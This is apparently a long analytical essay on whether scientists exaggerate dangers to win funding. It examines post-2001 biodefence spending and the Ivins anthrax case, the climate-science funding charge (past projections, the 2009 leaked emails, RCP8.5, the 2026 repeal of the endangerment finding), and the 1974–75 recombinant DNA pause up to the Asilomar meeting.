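The most serious accusation of self-interest concerns the anthrax letters themselves. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. It suggested that he had done so partly to create demand for the vaccine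 programme he had spent his career on, which was in trouble.

The FBI had pursued the wrong scientist for years before it turned to Ivins, and the government had paid the first man millions of dollars in a settlement. The FBI's scientific case against Ivins was also weaker than it claimed. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that the anthrax in the letters was consistent with a supply in Ivins's charge, but that science alone could not establish definitely where it had come from. The council did not examine the FBI's other evidence and took no view on Ivins's guilt.

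If the allegation is true, Ivins created the danger that justified his work, which no one else in these cases did. But investigators can get motive wrong more easily than any other part of an untried case, and the programme's revival after the attacks doesn't show that he intended it.

The source of the anthrax matters even without a verdict on Ivins. Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that nobody could tell what the letters implied about terrorists until investigators had ruled out a link with the American biodefence programme. If an insider sent them, they reveal little about what a group like al-Qaida could do, but they are good evidence that people with access to biodefence laboratories can be dangerous. The boom greatly increased the number of people with that access. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, NIAID's review of its own work, lists two national and nine regional high-security laboratories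 that the institute was helping to build. Sherman thought the expansion of laboratories might be "excessive, wasteful and perhaps even dangerous".

### A forecast that came due

In December 2008 a commission that Congress had set up under the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that, unless governments acted decisively and with great urgency, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

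No such attack took place. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but the United States blamed the Syrian government, not terrorists. Earlier that year somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, and nobody died. American criminal law defines a weapon of mass destruction so broadly that prosecutors applied the term to the home-made bombs at the Boston Marathon, but the commission plainly meant something larger.

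The commission itself contradicted one possible defence of its forecast, that governments had heeded the warning. In January 2010 it gave the United States an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Intelligence agencies and soldiers may have disrupted some plots, and the invasion of Afghanistan certainly ended al-Qaida's work there, but the invasion came seven years before the forecast.

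One failed forecast is still fairly weak evidence. Suppose the commission put the chance of an attack within five years at 60% and a sceptic put it at 5%. Five years without an attack had a probability of 40% if the commission was right and 95% if the sceptic was. The absence of an attack should therefore shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 95/40, or about 2.4. That matters, but someone who strongly trusted the commission at first could reasonably go on doing so.

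The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had criticised the forecast in 2010, arguing that such warnings routinely ignored how hard it would be for terrorists to organise and carry out an attack. That criticism deserves more credit than one written in 2014 because it was made before the outcome was known.

Experts continued to disagree about the danger. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 59 American specialists in biology and security about it. The specialists answered anonymously, saw how the group had answered, and then answered again, a method meant to draw on the group's knowledge without pressure to conform. In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, Boddie (2015) told a meeting in Geneva that the specialists disagreed widely about how likely a large attack was in the next ten years. They tended to think terrorists and other non-state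 groups were more likely than governments to use biological weapons. She used a scale from 5% to 75% to plot their estimates of how likely intelligence agencies were to give useful warning of an attack.

The Department of Homeland Security supported the study, and three of its four authors worked at a centre that studies biological threats. Both institutions would have benefited more from a finding that experts agreed the risk was high, which makes the reported disagreement more credible. Because the experts disagreed, a politician could have found a qualified person to supply either a frightening or a reassuring estimate.

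### The case for spending the money anyway

The best defence of the spending doesn't require an attack to be likely. Suppose that biodefence costs $6 billion a year, that a major attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and that preparation would avert 30% of it. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an attack in any year is above

6 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000) = 2%.

Even someone who thought an attack very unlikely could accept that. But the figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the damage could be $10 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and no evidence could show that the true chance was lower. The argument therefore depends heavily on forecasts of enormous death tolls, like Alibek's, which need more checking than they received. The same reasoning applies to natural pandemics, which had occurred far more often than such attacks.

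A second defence is deterrence, since terrorists may not bother with a weapon if the country has the remedy. Danzig argued in 2003 that a stockpile of the new drug would deter an attack. But in 2009, Willman reports, he warned that terrorists might respond to a stockpile of one antibiotic by developing a resistant strain. An opponent who can do that will not be deterred by a single remedy. Deterrence is a better argument for defences that work against many diseases, such as quick diagnosis and broad-spectrum drugs.

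The third defence is that the money proved useful against natural epidemics. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which took over much of the buying and developing of drugs against attacks. It was also responsible for pandemic influenza and new diseases. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA spent $959 million on antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, BARDA paid for the development of several vaccines, and scientists at NIAID helped to design one of the most successful. If those organisations had not existed, the country would have had to build them in a hurry.

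This is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the warnings about terrorists were accurate. A programme against pandemics could have achieved the same, and perhaps more. Bioterrorism money also upgraded many of the country's 2,000 or so public health laboratories, but *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of these laboratories, describes the surge as brief. According to Sell and Watson, by 2014 the proposed federal budget for state and local preparedness was 30% below its 2002 level, and the budget for hospitals was 46% below its 2006 level.

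Which products stayed in the emergency stockpile depended partly on who was selling them. In 2007 Sherman recommended buying masks for the whole population, at a cost of $100 million to $600 million. The government used up most of its masks in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never properly replaced them, so hospitals ran short in 2020. Anthrax vaccine had a more persistent supplier in Emergent BioSolutions, which made the only licensed one. CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007) reports that the company used more than 50 lobbyists in a campaign against a rival's $877 million contract, which the government then cancelled. In 2021 The New York Times reported that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for most of the previous decade.

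## The charge that climate scientists exaggerate to win funding

Climate forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of biological terrorism, which are almost impossible to score because such attacks have been so rare. Since 1970 scientists have published projections of how much the planet would warm as people burned coal, oil and gas, which release heat-trapping carbon dioxide. These projections can be compared with the actual temperatures recorded since. Governments pay for most of this research, and a small group of scientists has long accused the rest of exaggerating the danger to keep the money coming.

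### How the charge runs

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the fullest version of the charge in *Climate Science* (2008). He argues that the American government supported science after 1945 out of gratitude for radar and penicillin, but that by the end of the 1960s scientists had come to believe their support really depended on fear. He thinks fear gives scientists a reason to prolong the problems that gratitude would reward them for solving. He adds that universities increase the pressure because they take a share of each grant as overhead, spend it on administrators, and then need more and larger grants. Lindzen thinks this leaves science open to corruption, though he doesn't call it corruption in itself. He considers the risk especially high in a small field like climatology, which people easily associate with natural disasters.

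Lindzen was blunter in a 2006 Wall Street Journal article, which a reader copied onto RealClimate (2006), a blog run by climate scientists. He argued that scientists make ambiguous statements, people with an interest in alarm inflate them, and politicians respond with research money, which funds more alarm. He pointed out that federal spending on climate research had risen from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion, and said that dissenters had lost their grants. He told Fox News that even a scientist who only wanted to measure how the climate responds to carbon dioxide would have great difficulty. In a later interview with Freedom Research, he claimed that working scientists who disagree with climate alarm cannot get funding or publish.

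Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia and later the Cato Institute, also argued that scientists who compete for public money do better if their subject looks urgent. William Nierenberg, a physicist who had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, often appears beside Michaels in accounts of climate scepticism, but he could make his case without accusing anyone. The American Institute of Physics reports that he told a congressional hearing in 1995 that carbon dioxide was bound to influence the climate. He thought governments could safely wait before acting, because newer calculations suggested the gas would leave the atmosphere sooner than he had believed.

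Some of the accusers had financial stakes too. Climate Files describes a broadcast in which the television presenter Ted Koppel reported that the Western Fuels Association, a coal-industry group, had funded Michaels. Vice President Al Gore had tried to enlist Koppel against the sceptics, which Lindzen regarded as a witch hunt. But if a government grant is a reason to look harder at a scientist's claims, coal-industry funding is too.

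If money has distorted climate research, there should be evidence of it. Past projections should have overestimated warming, and journals should favour papers that report large effects. Scientists' private messages should show them inventing or altering data, and investigators with the opposite incentive should find less warming in their own studies.

### Past projections against the thermometer

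A temperature projection can be wrong because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers misjudged how much of those gases people would emit. Only the first error is a failure of climate science. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated the two. It examined 17 projections, 14 from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993 and the other three the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It compared each projection with the temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest, so no modeller could have adjusted a model to fit those temperatures.

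On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the 95% range for the difference included zero. Four showed too much warming and three too little. The climatologist Stephen Schneider co-wrote one of each kind, a 1971 projection that was too cool and a 1981 one that was too warm.

To allow for wrong guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. They calculated

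implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose that a model projected 0.8°C of warming from 2.0 watts of extra forcing, and the world actually received 1.5 watts and warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was a third too high, but the implied response is 1.48°C in both cases, so the model got the physics right. By this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent. Two of the others responded too strongly and one too weakly.

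If climate scientists had exaggerated for money, their models should mostly have predicted too much warming, but these misses show no clear bias in either direction. The test is fairly lenient, because measurements over a short period leave a wide margin of error. Some of the oldest models also had errors that cancelled out. They warmed too readily because they ignored the time the oceans take to heat up, but they also left out the warming from every gas except carbon dioxide. One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, is a NASA climate modeller and so had a stake in the result, though anyone can repeat the comparison from published figures. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only average temperature, and a scientist who wanted attention would have more room to exaggerate about storms, crops or extinctions.

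The critics' predictions can also be checked. In a 2012 letter to The New York Review of Books, Lindzen and two other physicists, Roger Cohen and William Happer, wrote that there had been no statistically significant warming for about fifteen years. They suggested that doubling carbon dioxide might eventually warm the planet by only 1°C, compared with the usual estimate of 3°C. The pause they relied on did not last. According to the World Meteorological Organization, the ten warmest years on record were 2015 to 2024, though that doesn't settle how much a doubling would eventually warm the planet.

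### Which results get published

In 2008, Michaels sorted about a year's climate papers in *Science* and *Nature* by whether they made the outlook better or worse than scientists had previously thought. He found 84 that made it worse and 10 that made it better. If both results were equally likely, the chance of a split that lopsided would be about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he concluded that the journals were biased.

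The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if unbiased research would produce good and bad news equally often. It would do so only if the earlier estimates were as likely to be too high as too low. If scientists had begun with cautiously low estimates, most honest corrections would have been bad news.

Other researchers have looked for missing studies. The results of small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around those of large, precise ones. If the imprecise studies mostly report larger effects, authors or editors may have discarded those that found small ones. In 2015 the economists Dominika Reckova and Zuzana Irsova applied this test to 48 estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. They found this pattern, and calculated that without it most of the literature would be consistent with a sensitivity of 1.4 to 2.3°C.

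Climate sensitivity is an awkward quantity for this test because imprecise estimates of it will tend to be too high even if every researcher publishes everything. In simple terms, sensitivity equals 3.7 divided by the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If that heat loss is really 1.2, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. A study that gets 0.8 will report 4.6°C, and one that errs equally in the other direction and gets 1.6 will report 2.3°C. The high estimate is further off than the low one and has a much wider margin of error, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies any uncertainty.

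In 2017 the biologists Christian Harlos, Tim Edgell and Johan Hollander reached the opposite conclusion after analyzing 1,154 experimental results from 120 climate papers. Results that showed no significant effect were not missing, even from the smallest studies. But authors reported larger effects in their abstracts than in the body of their papers, and the gap was widest in the most prestigious journals. This fits a milder version of the charge, in which scientists report all their data but put the most striking numbers where editors, journalists and grant panels will look first.

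### A bias towards caution

Scientists can also lose by raising an alarm. In February 1992 NASA researchers found high levels of a destructive chlorine compound above the Arctic and warned that a major hole in the ozone layer could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

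Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), tell this story to support their view that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, because their profession values restraint and because critics punish them for false alarms. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too dull. They also interviewed Jonathan Shanklin, a co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole, who suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those the IPCC published.

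People who reject the charge find their best evidence in sea level projections. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The 2007 report projected a total rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the models couldn't simulate it. The report mentioned the omission, but readers who saw only the range would have thought the outlook milder than many specialists did.

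The paper also gives the context of a quotation that critics often use against climate scientists, in which Schneider says that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. He was describing a conflict between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both." The full passage is less damning than the extract, although he did acknowledge a real temptation.

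Brysse and colleagues are not neutral. One of them, Michael Oppenheimer, had been a scientist at an environmental group and an IPCC author, and Lindzen names him as an example of an activist in an academic post. The reviews they rely on also overlap, and mostly found that temperature had risen about as projected. They counted emissions as underestimated because they were following the highest scenarios, but emissions later fell well below those scenarios. Their case is therefore stronger for sea level and ice than for climate science in general, but it is enough to show that scientists have reasons to understate danger as well as to exaggerate it.

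### The emails leaked in 2009

In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which keeps one of the main records of global temperature. Private records are among the better evidence of motive. Whoever chose these emails presumably wanted to embarrass the scientists, so any admission of fraud in the unit's correspondence should have been among them.

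The most notorious message was from Phil Jones, the unit's director, who in 1999 described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, not in measured temperatures. Researchers use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed, but some tree rings stopped tracking thermometer readings after about 1960. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization publication, Jones replaced the later tree-ring values with thermometer readings and didn't tell readers.

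The university asked Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, to lead a review. His team concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, but called the cover graph misleading. The team also tested the temperature record by downloading public weather-station data and writing its own program, which took under two days, and got much the same warming as the unit had. This test is better evidence than any judgement of character, because it would have exposed an altered record whatever the scientists' emails contained.

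The review was harsher about secrecy. It found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" at both the unit and the university. Jones had asked a colleague to delete emails about an IPCC report. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said the university had mishandled freedom of information requests, but by then it was too late to prosecute. In another message Jones promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if he had to redefine peer review. One was by Michaels and the economist Ross McKitrick. The report eventually cited it, but Lindzen's complaint that dissenters met hostility was plainly true in some cases.

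The inquiries had faults. Lord Oxburgh, who had business interests in low-carbon energy, chaired a second panel set up by the university, and its report was only a few pages long. The panel found no malpractice but was surprised that the unit had not worked closely with professional statisticians. Members of Parliament complained in 2011 that the Russell review had not properly investigated whether anyone had deleted emails. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation, who was more independent, examined the conduct of Michael Mann, an American climatologist whose messages were in the leak, and closed the case that year without finding misconduct.

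### People with the opposite stake

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised the statistics in some of Mann's work and shared the sceptics' doubts about weather stations. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to recalculate the temperature record. The Charles Koch Charitable Foundation, whose founder had made much of his fortune in oil refining, gave $150,000 of the project's first $620,000 or so. Anthony Watts, a sceptical blogger who had collected photographs of badly placed thermometers, promised to accept the result, whatever it was.

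The team used records from about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used. Where a station had moved or changed its instruments, their program split the record in two instead of adjusting it by hand. They checked separately whether growing cities or poor stations had inflated the trend. In October 2011 they reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, in line with the earlier groups' results, but Watts rejected the finding.

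Muller had written in 2003 that carbon dioxide would probably prove the greatest pollutant in human history, so he was not simply the sceptic converted by evidence that people sometimes describe. The funders' stake matters more than his previous opinion, and their money did not produce a lower figure. Berkeley Earth used many of the same thermometers as other groups, so it tested their handling of the data, not the data themselves. Muller's further claim in 2012 that people had caused nearly all the warming was less secure. He based it largely on how well a simple curve fitted the record, and Judith Curry, a climatologist who had worked on the project, declined to put her name to it.

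Exxon had far more to lose from climate policy than any research group had to gain. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) collects the temperature forecasts that the company's scientists recorded in internal documents and journal papers between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of these forecasts were consistent with later warming. On average they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as academic and government projections. In 1997 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years before.

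Some of the forecasts in Exxon's files were copied from other people's, but Exxon also ran its own models. In 1982 Roger Cohen, the head of one of its laboratories, wrote in an internal memo that the company's research agreed with the scientific consensus, which he gave as 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, plus or minus 1.5°C. Cohen had changed his mind about the science by the time he signed the letter with Lindzen and Happer thirty years later, but in 1982 he accepted the consensus figure while working for a company that had every reason to hope it was wrong.

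### Where the money goes

Cohen, Happer and Lindzen claimed in their letter that funding for climate science had grown by a factor of 15 since the early 1990s. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on what the federal government counted as climate spending.

| | 1993 ($ billion) | 2004 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science | 1.31 | 1.98 |
| Technology to reduce emissions | 0.85 | 2.87 |
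| All climate spending, including foreign aid | 2.35 | 5.09 |

Spending on science grew by 51% over those eleven years, or 9% after inflation, while its share of the total fell from 56% to 39%. Much of the science money paid for satellites. The office warned that changes in how agencies classified their work made the years hard to compare, but reclassification can't account for the difference between 51% growth and a fifteenfold rise. By Lindzen's 2006 figures, which start before 1990, spending grew perhaps sixfold.

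Daniel Kirk-Davidoff, who had once written a paper with Lindzen, also found a flaw in the logic. He argued in *Lindzen* (2006) that anyone who wanted to stifle dissent would want less money for climate research. Another passage on RealClimate argued that the most alarmed scientists were asking for spending on fuel efficiency and clean energy, and that this money would go mainly to engineers. One of the blog's scientists joked that if he wanted grants based on fear he would go into homeland security, and the biodefence budgets of those years support his point.

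But RealClimate partly agreed with Lindzen. Its main reply was that continued uncertainty, rather than alarm, attracts research money, and Lindzen also thinks the system rewards scientists for leaving problems unsolved. On that view, a climatologist has reason to describe the danger as serious enough to study but too uncertain to stop studying, which is a different bias from making it look as large as possible.

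A grant can raise a scientist's own income, within limits. American universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and the National Science Foundation normally lets them charge up to two more months to its grants. A professor on $120,000 for nine months could earn another $26,667, or 22%. Researchers at some institutes depend on grants for their whole salary, which is a much stronger incentive, while government scientists earn the same with or without them. Grants also bring staff, promotion and reputation. Scientists can gain these rewards by winning a grant on any subject, so the rewards encourage exaggeration only if the scientists who judge proposals prefer frightening ones. Nobody seems to have tested that by comparing rejected proposals with successful ones.

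The National Science Foundation, NASA and the Energy Department all funded Lindzen's own work, which counts against the strong claim that dissenters get no money. John Christy and Roy Spencer, two other prominent sceptics, used federal money to maintain a satellite temperature record for decades. But all three were already established, so their success is weak evidence about young researchers who never applied.

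William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who answered the 2012 letter, called it ludicrous to suggest that industry had no comparable incentives. He compared Yale's federal climate grants, which averaged $1.4 million a year, with ExxonMobil's sales of $467 billion. The comparison understates scientists' incentives, because a climate laboratory depends on climate grants far more than a university with many sources of income does. His stronger evidence was an advocacy group's estimate that ExxonMobil had given about $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to organisations that cast doubt on global warming.

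### Where the critics had a point

In 2007 an IPCC report said the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The glaciers are too thick to melt that fast. The claim came from a 1999 magazine interview with an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. The environmental group WWF repeated it in a report, which the IPCC then cited. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. When an Indian government paper disputed fears of rapid melting in 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Other glaciologists, including Graham Cogley of Trent University in Canada, traced the mistake, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010.

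This error is probably the best single example for the funding charge. Hasnain had by then joined an institute in Delhi that Pachauri ran, which was taking part in a European-funded project on the effects of Himalayan melting. That doesn't establish that anyone kept the error for the money, and carelessness is enough to explain it. But the error appeared in the volume on the effects of warming, which drew more on sources outside the scientific journals, and the good record of temperature projections doesn't show that this volume is reliable.

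A more consequential exaggeration concerned emissions. Researchers designed the RCP8.5 scenario to represent very high emissions, with the world burning about five times as much coal by 2100. Many later studies treated it as "business as usual", and newspapers reported the results as what would happen without new policies. The energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi challenged its assumptions about coal in 2017, and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. campaigned against its misuse. In 2020 Hausfather, who had led the study of past projections, and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that it was misleading to present it as the likely outcome. The IPCC said in 2021 that recent changes in energy had made emissions that high unlikely. Hausfather's role suggests that mainstream scientists do correct exaggerations, but by then the scenario had been in wide use for about a decade.

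Scientists corrected the problem faster when some newer climate models projected too much warming. Of 27 models that Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined in 2020, ten had a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, mostly because of how they represented clouds. Modellers compared them with past temperatures and found several implausible. For its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped simply averaging the models, used other evidence to constrain them, and put the likely range of climate sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C. The IPCC could have published the higher raw average if it had wanted to frighten governments.

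### The Energy Department's report and the endangerment finding

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report by five critics of mainstream climate science: Christy, Curry, McKitrick, Spencer and the physicist Steven Koonin. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming and that it would do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They gave much attention to RCP8.5 and the hot models. More than 85 scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, arguing that the five had used evidence selectively and mistakenly. In September the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

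The Energy Secretary had chosen the five himself, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that his department had broken the law on advisory committees. As evidence about the climate, their report has the same weakness that Lindzen sees in the other side's work, because a funder with a known preference selected the experts.

The change of government also offers a rough test of the funding charge. Federal officials now favour reassuring conclusions about the climate, and Prof Ben Santer, a leading climatologist, calls their cuts to climate research "insane" in an interview with Carbon Brief. If American scientists supplied whatever conclusion their funders preferred, they should have begun to play down the danger. Instead, dozens publicly contradicted the department. The test is suggestive at most, because they may have been protecting reputations they had already built or expecting a later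 government to restore the money.

The department published its report on the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, its formal conclusion in 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on vehicle emissions depended on that finding. The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes the EPA's reasons as primarily legal. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, whatever the science shows.

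CBS News' *Trump administration sued over reversal of key climate finding* reported that seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week. In March, 24 states joined a second case. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that environmental and health groups filed another suit in June over the procedure the EPA had followed. In August, the Watts Up With That? blog post *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained that the appeals court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people challenge it, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026). The repeal remains in force, and because the EPA defends it mainly on legal grounds, the judges may decide the case without ruling on whether climate scientists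 exaggerated.

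## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974–75

The biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA in 1974 wanted some research to stop, including their own. They were not asking for more research money, but they stood to gain control over the rules and, before long, ownership of the technique.

To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut DNA from different sources with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA that the same enzyme has cut, and a second enzyme seals the join. One of the pieces is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. If a bacterium takes up the joined ring, it copies the foreign DNA too, and within a day it can have billions of descendants that carry it. Biologists call this cloning. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in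 the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria there, including some that cause disease.

### From a telephone call to a public letter

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began preparing to clone genes from SV40 in *E. coli*. She wanted to learn how the genes of SV40, a monkey virus, cause tumours in hamsters. The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how she explained her plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus's genes might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. On 28 June 1971 he telephoned Berg and urged him to stop.

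For that to happen, the bacterium would have to survive outside the laboratory, keep the virus's genes, and either pass them to human cells or make something harmful from them. In 1971 nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

Berg recalls in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that he thought the call outrageous, but he began asking other people what they thought. That summer he lectured at a school in Sicily where, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. He could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk, and it might expose people who had no say in it. By the end of the year he had postponed it. His colleague David Jackson had already joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, the first time anyone had combined DNA from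 two unrelated sources, but nobody in the laboratory put the result into a living cell.

In 1972 Mertz discovered that the restriction enzyme EcoRI made joining DNA so easy that, she says, a bright high school student might manage it. She built SV40 plasmids that could in theory have multiplied in *E. coli*, then destroyed them in a steriliser.

About 100 scientists met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that they found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus, but not about a bacterium carrying its genes. One participant, Francis Black of Yale, worried that safety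 precautions would reduce the number of research grants. He thought controlling cancer might be worth even five or ten deaths. Berg then had his staff tested for SV40 antibodies and found that all had been exposed, though none was ill.

Meanwhile Stanley Cohen, who worked near Berg at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and cloned the result. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference, an annual research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter, published in *Science* that September, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

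The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then other researchers were writing to ask him and Cohen for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked". In April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

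Cohen was not there. According to an account Fredrickson cites, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. Cohen feared that a group without plasmid experts would single out his field, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter, and Boyer signed too. Cohen's signature is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because he also wanted to protect his own line of research.

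### What the letter stopped

*Science* printed the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
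- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The letter was more lenient about experiments with animals' own DNA. It advised scientists to weigh these carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop. It also did not ask anyone to stop studying tumour viruses by ordinary methods. The request was narrower than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that people often remember, and that the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes.

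The signatories also acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that few experimental data existed. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They raised an alarm but hardly inflated the threat, since they forecast no deaths and said how little anyone knew.

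The National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the pause, though there were no inspectors to check. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his own plasmid experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, complained that the letter was pompous.

### The meeting of February 1975

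The second Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February. Berg asked for suggestions but drew up the final invitation list himself. According to Fredrickson, it had about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them experts in molecular biology or related fields. A few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

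Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, was almost absent from the meeting. Berg offered a place to one of its leading members, Jonathan Beckwith, who declined because he did not want to be the only person there opposed to the work. The organisers considered inviting another member, Ethan Signer of MIT, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. The group sent an open letter that asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say and compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

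David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of the field, told the Science History Institute that Baltimore also excluded commercial uses. The organisers feared that ethical and political arguments would obscure the technical ones. Leaving these questions out made agreement easier, but the participants therefore considered only accidents, not deliberate uses of the technique.

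The participants lacked some of the right expertise even on accidents. When a working group proposed detailed restrictions on plasmid research, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled bacteria that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and another British researcher presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The meeting moved too fast for participants to absorb this, and scientists did not dismiss the idea that K-12 could easily become dangerous until another conference in 1977. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that the proposals would become legislation.

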